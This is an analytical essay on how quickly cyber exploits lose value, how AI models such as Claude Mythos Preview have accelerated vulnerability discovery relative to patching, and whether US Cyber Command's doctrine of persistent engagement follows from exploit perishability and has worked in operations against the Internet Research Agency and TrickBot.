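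| 10.8% | Chrome, in Herr and colleagues | 6.1 years | 56% |
| 13.5% | Implied by the mean life of 6.9 years in Ablon and Bogart | 4.8 years | 48% |
| 20% | Top of the range in the first version of *Taking Stock* | 3.1 years | 33% |
| 21.9% | Android, in Herr and colleagues | 2.8 years | 29% |

The half-life of about 12 years does not fit the rest of RAND's results. It corresponds to a loss of 5.7 percent of exploits a year, but a mean life of 6.9 years implies a loss of 13.5 percent a year if the risk is constant. The 5.7 percent is the median of annual rates that varied widely, so a few very bad years hardly affect it. Ablon and Bogart also calculated it from a wider group of exploits, including some that had disappeared when code was rewritten and some whose fate was uncertain. A half-life of around five years is therefore a safer estimate from the same data.

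If rediscovery alone removes 5.7 percent of the stock each year, the half-life is 11.8 years. If changes to the code destroyed another 10 percent each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the half-life would fall to 4.2 years. A tool that depends on four flaws, as Stuxnet did, would have a half-life of just under three years if each flaw had an independent 5.7 percent annual risk of loss, and about nine months if that risk were 20 percent.

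### What a patch leaves behind

These half-lives measure how long a flaw stays secret, but an exploit can still do great damage after the flaw is known. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue 59 days before WannaCry began using the exploit to lock computers on 12 May 2017. The ransomware spread between machines without anyone clicking on anything, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

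EternalBlue thus did its greatest known damage after it had become useless against well-maintained networks. The NSA had lost its secret, and others could now use the exploit too. Attackers who learn of a flaw from its patch must build an exploit before the target installs the patch. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and finished 71 percent of their exploits within a month.

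An exploit stays more useful after a patch is released if the attacker can choose among many targets. Suppose 5 percent of machines are still unpatched. An attacker who needs one particular machine has a 5 percent chance of finding it vulnerable, while one who can use any of 20 unrelated machines has a 64 percent chance that at least one is vulnerable. The exploit is therefore more useful to a state that wants to disrupt a whole industry than to one that must disable a specific radar.

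Some equipment stays vulnerable far longer than that. Ablon and Bogart noted that industrial control systems often have to keep old versions of software. Even the 21 exploits that BUSBY lost when code was rewritten might still work against such systems.

### AI that finds flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it considered too good at hacking to release widely. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's researchers had already used it to find thousands of serious ones.

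Many of the vulnerabilities were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the widely used video software FFmpeg, had survived 16 years of human review and intensive automated testing, though the researchers thought attackers would struggle to exploit it. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

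The model's ability to write exploits had improved even more sharply. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos a set of Firefox flaws that the next version had already fixed. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit overnight and had one by morning. BUSBY's specialists typically needed 22 days. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most worried by Mythos's ability to combine the pieces into a complete attack. By October, an unreleased Anthropic model had built demonstration exploits for Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, according to TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026). The Chrome exploit combined four flaws.

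Anthropic gave Mythos first to a group of companies and open-source projects under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that the project had about 50 partners and had uncovered more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The effect soon appeared in public records. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. (A CVE is an entry in the standard public catalogue of flaws.)

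Some dispute how exceptional Mythos was. The security firm Aisle claimed that smaller models found some of the same flaws, though both Aisle and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the question. Recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is also much easier than finding it among millions of lines, so Aisle's result is stronger evidence if the smaller models had to search for the flaws themselves. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Neither objection applies to the Firefox result, which concerned writing exploits. Aisle's claim, if true, is the more alarming possibility for shelf life, because a flaw that cheap models can find will not stay secret for long, however far ahead Anthropic's best model is.

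By 2 November, outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the vulnerability candidates on Anthropic's dashboard and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 percent) as valid, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

A valid flaw may not be useful to an attacker. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review from a security company, traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

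### How quickly the repairs come

Repair has been much slower than discovery. When Anthropic announced Mythos, software makers had fully patched less than 1 percent of the potential flaws it had found. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and 97 had been patched, according to figures from the company's dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026). The patch rate was somewhat higher for the most serious flaws, at 75 out of 530, according to an article on longform.social. The article also quoted Anthropic as saying that some open-source maintainers, who are often overstretched, had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

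VulnCheck found that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's list of candidate flaws grew by nearly 12,000 to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15 to 217. VulnCheck called this a staggering failure.

That comparison is harsher than the evidence supports. Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of the 37,966, so they could not have fixed them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and that human review was the bottleneck. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's account with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that part of the criticism rested on a misreading. The public list also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

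The number of fixes is uncertain. Anthropic updates its list infrequently, and VulnCheck's catalogue already had 442 entries, about twice the 217 fixes on that list. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws across 680 projects. About 12 percent of the flaws had therefore been patched, or 4 percent if the correct count was 217. Most of the reported flaws were still unpatched even at the higher rate, although some of the reports may have been only weeks old.

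There are also early signs that flaws are being rediscovered faster. The number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But such a sudden jump could also reflect a change in record-keeping, so it can't be compared with the rediscovery rates from 2017.

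Researchers who find a software flaw customarily give the maker 90 days before they publish it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own period to 45 days for most flaws and, from 2027, to 30 days for those of high or critical severity. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the change to the growing likelihood that AI will lead others to the same flaws. A shorter deadline pressures makers to hurry, but if they miss it, attackers learn about a flaw that has no patch.

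### Shorter lives and cheaper replacements

AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than repairing them or installing patches. Suppose outsiders used to take five years to find a typical flaw, and repair and installation took another six months. If AI cuts the search to six months, an exploit for that flaw lasts one year instead of five and a half. But if the increase in reports stretches repair and installation to 18 months, the exploit lasts two years, and faster searching alone cannot bring that below 18 months.

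AI could also speed up repair. Carlini and colleagues noted that the improvements that made Mythos better at exploiting flaws also made it better at patching them. But a maker still has to test each patch, and the owner of a power plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install it. The usable life of exploits will probably shrink most for phones and browsers that update themselves, and least for old industrial equipment. Faster discovery of "immortal" flaws only hurts defenders, because more attackers learn of them and nobody issues a patch.

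Faster discovery also changes how a stockpile shrinks. The half-life calculation assumes that exploits expire independently, so a state with 20 of them and a yearly loss of 5.7 percent should lose about one a year. But a new model that scans a whole operating system may expose several in the same week. Mythos found old flaws, which had seemed safest because people had missed them for so long, so planners can no longer treat an exploit's age as good evidence that it will last.

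Attackers can use the same tools to replace what they lose. At BUSBY's mean life of 6.9 years, a group that finds 20 usable flaws a year will eventually hold about 138. If the mean life fell to one year, the group would have to find 138 a year to keep the same stock, which would once have required many more specialists. Searching is now cheap, but finding flaws good enough to use is harder. The most serious flaw from the $20,000 search of OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine but not take control of it. In FreeBSD, a related system, Mythos built an exploit that gave an outsider complete control.

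How long attackers can keep replacing exploits depends on how many flaws there are, which experts disputed long before Mythos. Ablon and Bogart cite the security specialist Dan Geer, who thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them, and Schneier, who thought they were plentiful. If flaws are scarce, systematic scanning could eventually leave attackers with little to find in well-maintained software. Otherwise, attackers can soon replace each exploit they lose to a patch. Anthropic's list of candidate flaws grew from about 23,000 in May to nearly 38,000 in November, with no sign that flaws are running out, though the company was covering more software over that period.

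Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, because developers will be able to find flaws before they release new code. They also expect a difficult transition, in which attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly. The evidence up to late 2026 fits the transition better than the long-run gain, since discovery has accelerated and most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source projects remain unpatched. Under these conditions, a state that has saved a few old exploits has more to lose than one that can quickly find new ones.

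## What is persistent engagement, and does it follow from perishability?

A state whose exploits expire quickly has to keep finding new ones, but it doesn't obviously have to keep using them. In 2018, US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's operations in cyberspace, nevertheless committed itself to *persistent engagement*, which means continuously contesting adversaries below the level of armed conflict. The Pentagon's cyber strategy of the same year added the instruction to *defend forward* by disrupting malicious cyber activity at its source, outside American networks.

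The theory behind this change came from Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati. They first set it out in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). With Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command, they developed it into a book, *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), which they summarised in the National Interest article *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*. They argued against the earlier American policy of building elaborate cyber capabilities and holding them ready to threaten a response. The Pentagon called that policy a "doctrine of restraint" in its 2015 strategy.

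### From constant contact to initiative persistence

The theory starts from the fact that computer networks are interconnected. Armies normally meet at a border, or after one has travelled, but a hacker can reach a connected machine in another country almost instantly. Every state with connected networks is therefore in *constant contact* with its rivals, as well as with allies, companies and criminals.

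Cyberspace itself also keeps changing. Harknett (2017) pointed out in *Cyber Persistence* that every new version of a program and every new piece of hardware changes what a state has to secure. Companies and individuals make most of these changes for their own reasons, so no government controls where the next flaw will appear.

Cyberspace is nevertheless hard to break as a whole. The book describes it as "macro-resilient" and "micro-vulnerable." A Lowy Institute review explains that the internet has few single points of failure, but its designers built it to make access easy, so individual machines are open to intrusion. In another review, *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition*, Perkovich (2022) writes that a state would gain little by crashing the internet but can gain a great deal by using it to reach other countries' money and secrets.

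The usual way to do so is the *cyber fait accompli*, a limited gain that a state takes at another's expense and keeps because the victim doesn't know about the loss, or cannot or will not respond. *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2020) adapts the idea from research on territorial disputes. When Russia took Crimea in 2014, for example, it made a limited gain and left its opponents to choose between accepting the loss and escalating. A cyber example is China's theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. The gain need not be quick. The security company Mandiant reported in 2013 that Chinese operators stealing intellectual property stayed inside a network for 356 days on average.

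This differs from coercion, which requires the victim to give in to a demand. A thief can copy an aircraft design without any decision by its owner. In a territorial dispute, an attacker looks for gaps in the defender's red lines, so the defender can help itself by drawing them more clearly, but a hacker looks for flaws in software, which clearer warnings don't fix.

Fischerkeller illustrated the point with the flaw behind EternalBlue. Within seven months of its exposure in April 2017, attackers had used it for the WannaCry ransomware, the destructive NotPetya malware, a program that intercepted bank traffic, and another that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. A government that concentrated on the flaw needed only to get the patch installed, without having to foresee each of these uses as it would if it relied on red lines.

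A long campaign of cyber theft can change the balance of power between states, whereas a fait accompli on land usually yields a small piece of territory. North Korea reportedly stole $2 billion between 2016 and 2019, which helped pay for its nuclear and missile programmes. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, noted that this was more than three times what it had made from counterfeiting in four decades. Fischerkeller cited estimates that China's theft of intellectual property costs the American economy between $250 billion and $600 billion a year, but this range is very wide, and China does not necessarily gain what the United States loses.

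Harknett argued that blocking an intrusion hardly reduces an attacker's ability to try again: "You can defend, but you cannot attrite." Brodie's bomber force had to stop if it lost too many planes on each raid, but a hacker whose attempt fails has usually lost only some time and perhaps one tool.

The theorists conclude that security in cyberspace depends on *initiative persistence*. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, describe this as anticipating how others will exploit one's own vulnerabilities, using the capacity to exploit theirs, and continually seizing and keeping the initiative in both. This includes more than attacks. Fischerkeller cited the NSA's decision to tell Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows 10 before rivals could use it. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2020.

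### Three strategic environments

Harknett presented the argument as a successor to Brodie's. In C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), he said that for thousands of years a state's safety had depended on its own ability to attack and defend. The atomic bomb made defence hopeless, so Brodie and others tried to stay safe by persuading the enemy not to attack. Deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, and Harknett thought that standard was useless in cyberspace, where something is always happening.

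The theory therefore distinguishes three strategic environments, each with its own route to security. In *Cyber Persistence Theory*, a review in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Ward (2023) wrote that security comes through war in the conventional environment, through the absence of war in the nuclear one, and through an alternative to war in the cyber one.

| | Conventional | Nuclear | Cyber |
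|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence | The advantage varies, from attackers in the blitzkrieg to defenders in trench warfare | No adequate defence exists | Defence can succeed for the moment, but attacks continue |
| Where security comes from | A strategy that suits the prevailing advantage | The enemy's expectation of retaliation | Keeping the initiative |
| When a state acts | Occasionally, in crises and wars | Ideally never | Continuously |
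| Sign of success | The state wins, or holds what it has | Nobody attacks | Rivals' operations do not add up to strategic gains |

In a later presentation, *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments*, Harknett explained why the nuclear column is so unusual. Nuclear weapons deter, he argued, because nobody can dispute how much damage they would do. The slaughter at Verdun in 1916 was also enormous, but it did not stop commanders from attacking again the next day, because they could hope for a better result. A cyber threat leaves similar room for hope, since the target may expect to patch the flaw in time or doubt that the tool works.

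The environments overlap more than the table suggests. Nuclear forces depend on computers, and Fischerkeller, in *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, warned that penetrating an opponent's nuclear command networks could mean its second strike was no longer assured. One side might see such an intrusion as routine exploitation while the other sees it as preparation for a disarming attack.

A more basic objection is that cyberspace may not need its own theory. In *Cyber Deterrence Is Dead! Long Live “Integrated Deterrence”!*, Van de Velde (2023) argued that the United States could not end Russian support for separatists in Ukraine by threatening air strikes, and that naval threats alone would not stop China from building islands. If small provocations are also hard to deter on land and at sea, the severity of a hostile act may matter more than whether it occurs in cyberspace. Van de Velde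 accepted that hostile activity is much more frequent in cyberspace. But persistent engagement theory requires the difference in frequency to be large enough to change how states obtain security, which is harder to show than the difference itself.

### Where perishability enters

Cyber Command's 2018 vision document, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, directly links constant contact to perishability. It describes an environment in which new flaws keep appearing, no capability stays effective indefinitely, and "no advantage is permanent".

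However, perishability is neither necessary nor sufficient for the main conclusion of persistent engagement theory, which depends on contact between states and a steady supply of new flaws. If exploits never expired, states would still be in constant contact, and a rival that had once found a way in could keep stealing forever, so the pressure to act against it would be greater than it is now. Conversely, if exploits expired within weeks but every important network were isolated and reachable only through a difficult spy mission, states would have to renew their tools constantly but would have no reason to engage each other every day.

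Perishability adds a reason to act early, since a foothold in a rival's network may be gone by the time a crisis begins. According to Ward, the book argues that planners who want to hold particular cyber targets at risk misunderstand how fast cyberspace changes, and would do better to seize opportunities as they arise. This change also gives states a reason to keep looking for flaws, because an update that removes one may introduce another.

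A state can also make its rivals' tools expire sooner by exposing them. Cyber Command has posted malware it found during its operations to VirusTotal, a public website where security companies can examine it. In a 2020 essay, Paul Nakasone, who then commanded Cyber Command, and Michael Sulmeyer wrote that these disclosures had protected millions of systems and made the exposed malware less useful.

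Yet exposing a rival's tool achieves less as tools become more perishable. Ablon and Bogart measured an average life of 6.9 years. If the risk of loss is the same at every age, exposing a tool deprives its owner of nearly seven years of use on average. If tools lasted only a year, exposing one would remove a year of use, and much of that loss would have happened anyway. A rival that can quickly build a replacement loses even less. Harknett's remark about attrition therefore applies to American operations too. If blocking attacks does little to reduce the attacker's capacity, exposing tools one at a time may not do much either. According to the theory, sustained pressure also deprives the rival of time, confidence and freedom to choose its next move. That is plausible, but it depends on how organisations respond to pressure and doesn't follow from the short life of exploits.

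### What else could follow from short-lived tools?

Axelrod and Iliev's timing model supports only part of the case for early use. A short shelf life is a reason to use a tool somewhat sooner, but if the tool is unlikely to work again after it is used, there is also reason to be selective about when to use it.

Van de Velde drew almost the opposite conclusion from perishability. He expected cyber operations to have their greatest effect early in a crisis, before fighting starts, and to lose it quickly as both sides tighten their defences, so a state would want its best tools ready for that moment. He asked whether Cyber Command's teams should spend their time frustrating everyday theft and propaganda or preparing to disable military systems in a war that might never come. He wanted part of the force to concentrate on strategic deterrence and controlling escalation.

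Fischerkeller and colleagues replied that the two jobs overlap, because daily operations train the force, secure the military's own networks and reveal targets that could be useful in a war. They conceded that a state needs tailored access and tools for some specialised, well-protected wartime targets. This is a considerable concession, because if a tool designed for one air-defence network would be wasted on everyday competition, its owner has to hold it back, even though it may expire. Some supporters of persistent engagement already include such preparation in the concept. An article in War on the Rocks describes it as maintaining access to adversaries' networks and placing capabilities there before a crisis begins, which would make the doctrine partly a way of keeping reserved capabilities usable.

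Others think short-lived tools are a reason for restraint. If both sides fear that their tools will soon expire, each has an incentive to strike early in a crisis, and both might be safer if neither did. A Cato Institute paper on cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 found few aggressive attacks aimed at a dramatic, decisive effect. Attacks did not generally provoke more attacks, nor did they deter them. The paper argued that a more offensive American policy would increase the risk of escalation without making operations more effective.

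The three theorists replied in The National Interest that the feared escalation had not happened since 2018, while American restraint had coincided with bolder behaviour by adversaries and with strategic losses. Both observations are useful but limited. Rivals were becoming more capable during the years of restraint, so they might have acted more boldly whatever the United States did. And the record since 2018 comes from everyday competition. Fischerkeller and colleagues themselves wrote in 2023 that no state had used cyber capabilities in a militarised crisis between nuclear-armed peers, and that nobody knew whether using them would calm or inflame such a crisis.

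An article in the online journal Lawfare called limited escalation risk the linchpin of persistent engagement as an alternative to restraint. The Lowy Institute's reviewer argued that if competition below armed conflict can be as consequential as war, a state that is losing may not keep it below armed conflict. Fischerkeller has acknowledged a similar danger, warning that "winning too much" could lead an opponent to take up arms to recover its losses. Lin and Smeets likewise argued in *What is absent from the U.S. Cyber Command 'vision'* that a United States more powerful in cyberspace would not necessarily be more secure.

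Perishability might also favour defence. A patch disarms every attacker who relied on the flaw, while an operation against one rival leaves the others untouched. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) thought that if constant contact results from a lack of defensible borders, building fortifications is a more natural response than striking back.

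The theorists reply that a purely defensive state lets its opponents decide when and where to act. Operations abroad can reveal an attacker's methods before it uses them against the state's own networks, which helps defenders fix the right flaws. The theorists also argue that offence and defence are hard to separate. The Lowy Institute's reviewer quotes a passage from the book in which a defender watches an intruder, protects part of the network, leaves another part open to learn more, and uses what it learns to break into the intruder's own system, all within minutes.

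This is a good argument against defence alone, but it doesn't tell a government how much to spend on each activity. Initiative persistence includes finding and patching one's own flaws, so a country could follow it with a large repair programme and very few operations abroad. The flaws that AI models have found since April 2026 are being repaired slowly, which makes that option look more attractive, because a country can fix many known weaknesses without needing foreign operations to discover them.

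### Is persistent engagement a form of deterrence?

In the same 2023 article, Van de Velde called persistent engagement "the operational implementation of cyber deterrence". He reasoned that the United States had answered theft and influence operations mainly with indictments and diplomatic complaints, so its adversaries profited and faced almost no consequences. He expected constant American interference to impose consequences and gradually discourage them. Ward's favourable review of the book appeared in the same issue of *Joint Force Quarterly*, and the three theorists wrote to the journal because they feared that two such different accounts would confuse readers.

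They insisted in their letter that persistent engagement is an alternative to deterrence. Deterrence relies on a threat to react if the opponent does something in future. Persistent engagement is meant to work through what a state is already doing, by closing flaws, exposing malware and disrupting campaigns. This may also discourage adversaries, but they described that effect as a possible by-product. Harknett had made the same distinction in 2017 between a strategy of deterrence and a deterrent effect. A locked door may discourage burglars, but the lock is still useful against those it does not discourage.

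This dispute is partly about words, because Van de Velde uses "deterrence" for almost anything that makes an adversary less willing to act. Cyber Command also gave him grounds for his reading. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Cyber Command claimed in its 2018 vision that persistent engagement would help with coercion and setting norms, while the 2020 essay by Nakasone and Sulmeyer was less ambitious. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, writing in the *Policy Roundtable* by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, also thought Cyber Command believed that adversaries would recognise the accumulating costs of aggression and learn its limits.

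The two interpretations predict different things. If persistent engagement works by deterrence, adversaries should eventually attempt fewer operations, and the United States has a reason to let them know it is causing their difficulties. If it works as the letter claims, adversaries may try as often as before but achieve less. Secrecy would then do no harm, and counting attempted intrusions would be a poor test of success.

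The two sides agree about the most serious attacks. Van de Velde thought that a state that shut down much of the American power grid would probably see its own grid shut down in return. Fischerkeller and Harknett accepted that deterrence appears to prevent cyber operations equivalent to an armed attack, and thought that the United States' conventional weapons already provided that deterrence. Their evidence is that no state has launched such an operation against the country. But as Van de Velde noted, adversaries also have no reason to launch one in peacetime, so the absence of such operations is weak evidence that the threat of retaliation stops them.

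Below that level, all of them doubt that threats of severe punishment are believable. The United States will not black out Chinese cities in response to the theft of source code. Fischerkeller and Harknett added that milder penalties have a poor record. They cited research on nearly 200 cases, which found that American economic sanctions achieved their goals about 30 percent of the time and lost force as their targets learned to evade them. They also blamed Washington for leaving its red lines and punishments vague, which Schelling had warned would invite small probes. But the same vague policy covers armed attacks, where they think deterrence works, so vagueness cannot be the whole explanation. The size of the punishment the United States could plausibly inflict probably explains more of the difference.

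They went further and argued that penalties for cyber theft can never become prohibitive, because the thief's gains keep accumulating while the effect of each sanction fades. This does not quite follow, because a state deciding whether to steal again should compare the gain from that theft with the additional punishment it would bring, regardless of what it gained before. If a theft worth $100 million reliably led to $150 million in new penalties, it would be a bad bargain even for a state that had already stolen billions. The argument works better for North Korea, which is already so heavily sanctioned that another theft adds little punishment, and which uses stolen money to evade existing sanctions.

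### From description to strategy

Even critics praise the theory's account of how states behave. Perkovich called its analysis of the structure of cyberspace its great strength and its policy advice its weakness. Healey and Snyder suspected that people are enthusiastic about the theory more because it describes recent cyber conflict well than because it might stabilise that conflict. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exploit other countries' networks continuously, but that alone does not show that the United States becomes safer by operating continuously as well.

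Harknett answers that a state has to derive its strategy from the environment and cannot impose one on it. On this view, states had to adopt the logic of nuclear deterrence because defence against the bomb was impossible. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because constant contact in cyberspace rules out waiting passively but leaves open many combinations of patching, spying, diplomacy and disruption. Perkovich added that people built cyberspace and can alter it, so policy can change some of its present structure.

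The right strategy may also differ between states in the same environment. Perkovich thought America's adversaries, with the possible exception of China, have much to gain and little to lose from cyber competition, while American companies and citizens have more to lose. A method that suits a poor country under sanctions may not be the best for a rich country with much to protect.

Rovner interpreted the same behaviour differently, seeing most cyber competition as an *intelligence contest*, in which rival services steal information, protect their own and try to corrupt the other side's. Spies have always done these things without expecting to win outright. The roundtable's editors pointed out that if he is right, states cannot achieve victory and may already have settled many of the rules through long practice. Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that the scale of cyber operations makes them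 more than espionage. North Korea's thefts support their view, since the stolen money directly pays for missiles. Russian attempts to undermine confidence in elections fit Rovner's account better, because intelligence services did similar work long before the internet.

The theory also predicts that rivals will learn each other's limits through repeated clashes, without negotiating them. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this *agreed competition*, adapting a phrase of Herman Kahn's. Another article in Lawfare argued that such learning, combined with clear signals of limited intent, should reduce the danger of escalation, though a state could still misjudge how much its rival valued a target. The book proposed reinforcing these limits through international law and responding to violations with American operations. Perkovich found no explanation of why Russia, Iran or North Korea would accept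 limits that the United States had interpreted for them. Healey and Snyder doubted that rivals even agree on what counts as a move. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore finance, and the exposure of Russian doping in sport.

The theory is also hard to falsify. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett accept that a state can follow the logic of cyberspace and still lose to more skilled opponents, but they argue that a state that ignores this logic "will most certainly lose". A defeat therefore fits the theory whether or not the state followed that logic, so the most informative case would be a state that got results by other means. Healey and Snyder offer the example of the Obama administration, which from 2013 made Chinese commercial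 espionage a central issue between the two governments. China later cut this espionage drastically, according to American officials and the security company FireEye. But in 2020 Fischerkeller was describing an extensive Chinese campaign of theft, so the political pressure may have worked for only a few years.

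## Has persistent engagement worked?

The United States has followed persistent engagement for eight years. Its operations have caused some useful, brief disruptions, but there is little sign that its most capable rivals gain less from hacking than they did in 2018. The feared escalation has not happened either.

### The policy in official strategies, 2018 to 2026

Two changes in August 2018 made it easier for Cyber Command to act on its new vision. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a classified order that let the defense secretary approve many operations without first getting other departments to agree. Congress classed secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which exempted them from the rules for covert action. Otto (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber chief* that Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber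 policy, still traces the department's posture to that year.

The government never separated persistent engagement from deterrence, although the theorists insisted that one was an alternative to the other. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, the national security adviser John Bolton said the memorandum would create "structures of deterrence". The Pentagon also wanted its cyber forces ready for war. Its *DoD Cyber Strategy 2018 Summary* (2018) set out plans to exploit enemy forces' dependence on computers, alongside operations by land, sea and air.

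The Biden administration changed little in its 2023 strategy, which The Record's *Pentagon's new cyber strategy takes lessons from offensive ops* described as a modest update. The Pentagon kept "defend forward" but acknowledged that cyber capabilities deter very little if a state holds them in reserve or uses them on their own. Two of the strategy's drafters defended its modesty in War on the Rocks, explaining that it treated cyber operations as one tool among many within what the Pentagon then called integrated deterrence.

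In March 2026 the White House issued *Cyber Strategy for America*, which promised to disrupt threats before they reached American networks. In passages quoted by GovConWire, it said the government would act "swiftly, deliberately, and proactively" and would not limit its responses to cyberspace. The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* called this an evolution of persistent engagement that makes offensive operations a routine instrument of policy. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* said the document had four pages and a cover letter and did not discuss the resources needed to meet its goals. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* said the White House had not made any agency responsible for the actions it called for.

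The Pentagon has been writing a more detailed strategy to put this into effect. In early September 2026, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported that its release was probably days away. But Otto's report of Sutton's 22 September speech mentions no new strategy, and none seems to have been released. It is therefore still unknown whether the final text keeps the phrase "persistent engagement".

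Sutton's previews of the coming strategy suggest that the Pentagon will keep persistent engagement and use it for a larger purpose. In April she called the strategy a "pivot", according to The Record's *New Defense Department cyber strategy imminent, official says*. One of its three priorities was to gain an advantage below the level of armed conflict, which has been the aim of persistent engagement since 2018. The other two were to combine cyber operations with every other kind of military operation and to reorganise the cyber forces.

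Sutton and General Joshua Rudd, who now commands Cyber Command, both gave Congress written statements that month. Neither used the terms "persistent engagement" or "defend forward", but both expressed the ideas. Sutton (2026), in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, wrote that the United States must operate every day and seize the initiative. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, described "daily contact" with malicious actors and efforts to make their campaigns costlier for them and less damaging to the United States. But Rudd also gave deterrence its own section, and Sutton listed deterring war among the main purposes of the force.

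Sutton also told Congress that a purely defensive posture was no longer sufficient, although the Pentagon had officially abandoned that posture eight years earlier. The statement may be only rhetoric, or it may mean that the policy changed more on paper than in practice.

### Two operations before elections

Cyber Command's first well-known operation under the new policy targeted the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose employees had posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 election. In October 2018 the command messaged individual Russian operatives to tell them it had identified them. On 6 November, the day of the midterm elections, it cut off the company's internet access. The Washington Post, which revealed the operation the following February, reported that the block lasted a day or so while officials counted votes.

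A Russian news site connected to the company gave a different account. It said the attackers had damaged disks on an office server and wiped rented servers in Sweden and Estonia, but that the attack had failed and work had continued. Both sides had reasons to distort what happened, but the disruption was short by either account.

A short disruption could still have been enough, because false claims about a vote count are most useful during the count. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the company had planned anything for those hours. The company kept operating afterwards. In March 2020, Facebook and Twitter removed accounts that people in Ghana and Nigeria had been running on behalf of individuals linked to it.

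There is also some doubt about how much harm the company could do. Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, matched American Twitter users' survey answers to the posts they could have seen in 2016. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the company's accounts, and the researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. If the 2018 campaign was equally weak, stopping it for a day prevented little harm, even if the operation went well.

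The second operation, in autumn 2020, targeted TrickBot, a network of at least a million infected computers that Russian-speaking criminals used to install ransomware. American officials feared that somebody would use it to lock up voter rolls or the computers that report election results. On 22 September, infected machines began receiving a new configuration file that gave the address of their control server as 127.0.0.1. Every computer uses that address to refer to itself, so a machine that accepted the file would try to fetch instructions from itself and get none. The Washington Post later attributed the operation to Cyber Command.

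TrickBot's designers had prepared for the loss of their servers. An infected machine that could not reach them could look up a new address through a decentralised naming system, which no company or court could easily shut down. Microsoft then began its own campaign against the network under a court order. It identified 69 servers and disabled 62 of them. The criminals quickly added 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. By 20 October it had taken down 120 of 128, or 94 percent.

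Even that disruption weakened TrickBot for only weeks, or at most a few months. By the spring of 2021 the security company Check Point ranked it as the most common malware in the world, and its operators used it until early 2022, when they switched to newer tools.

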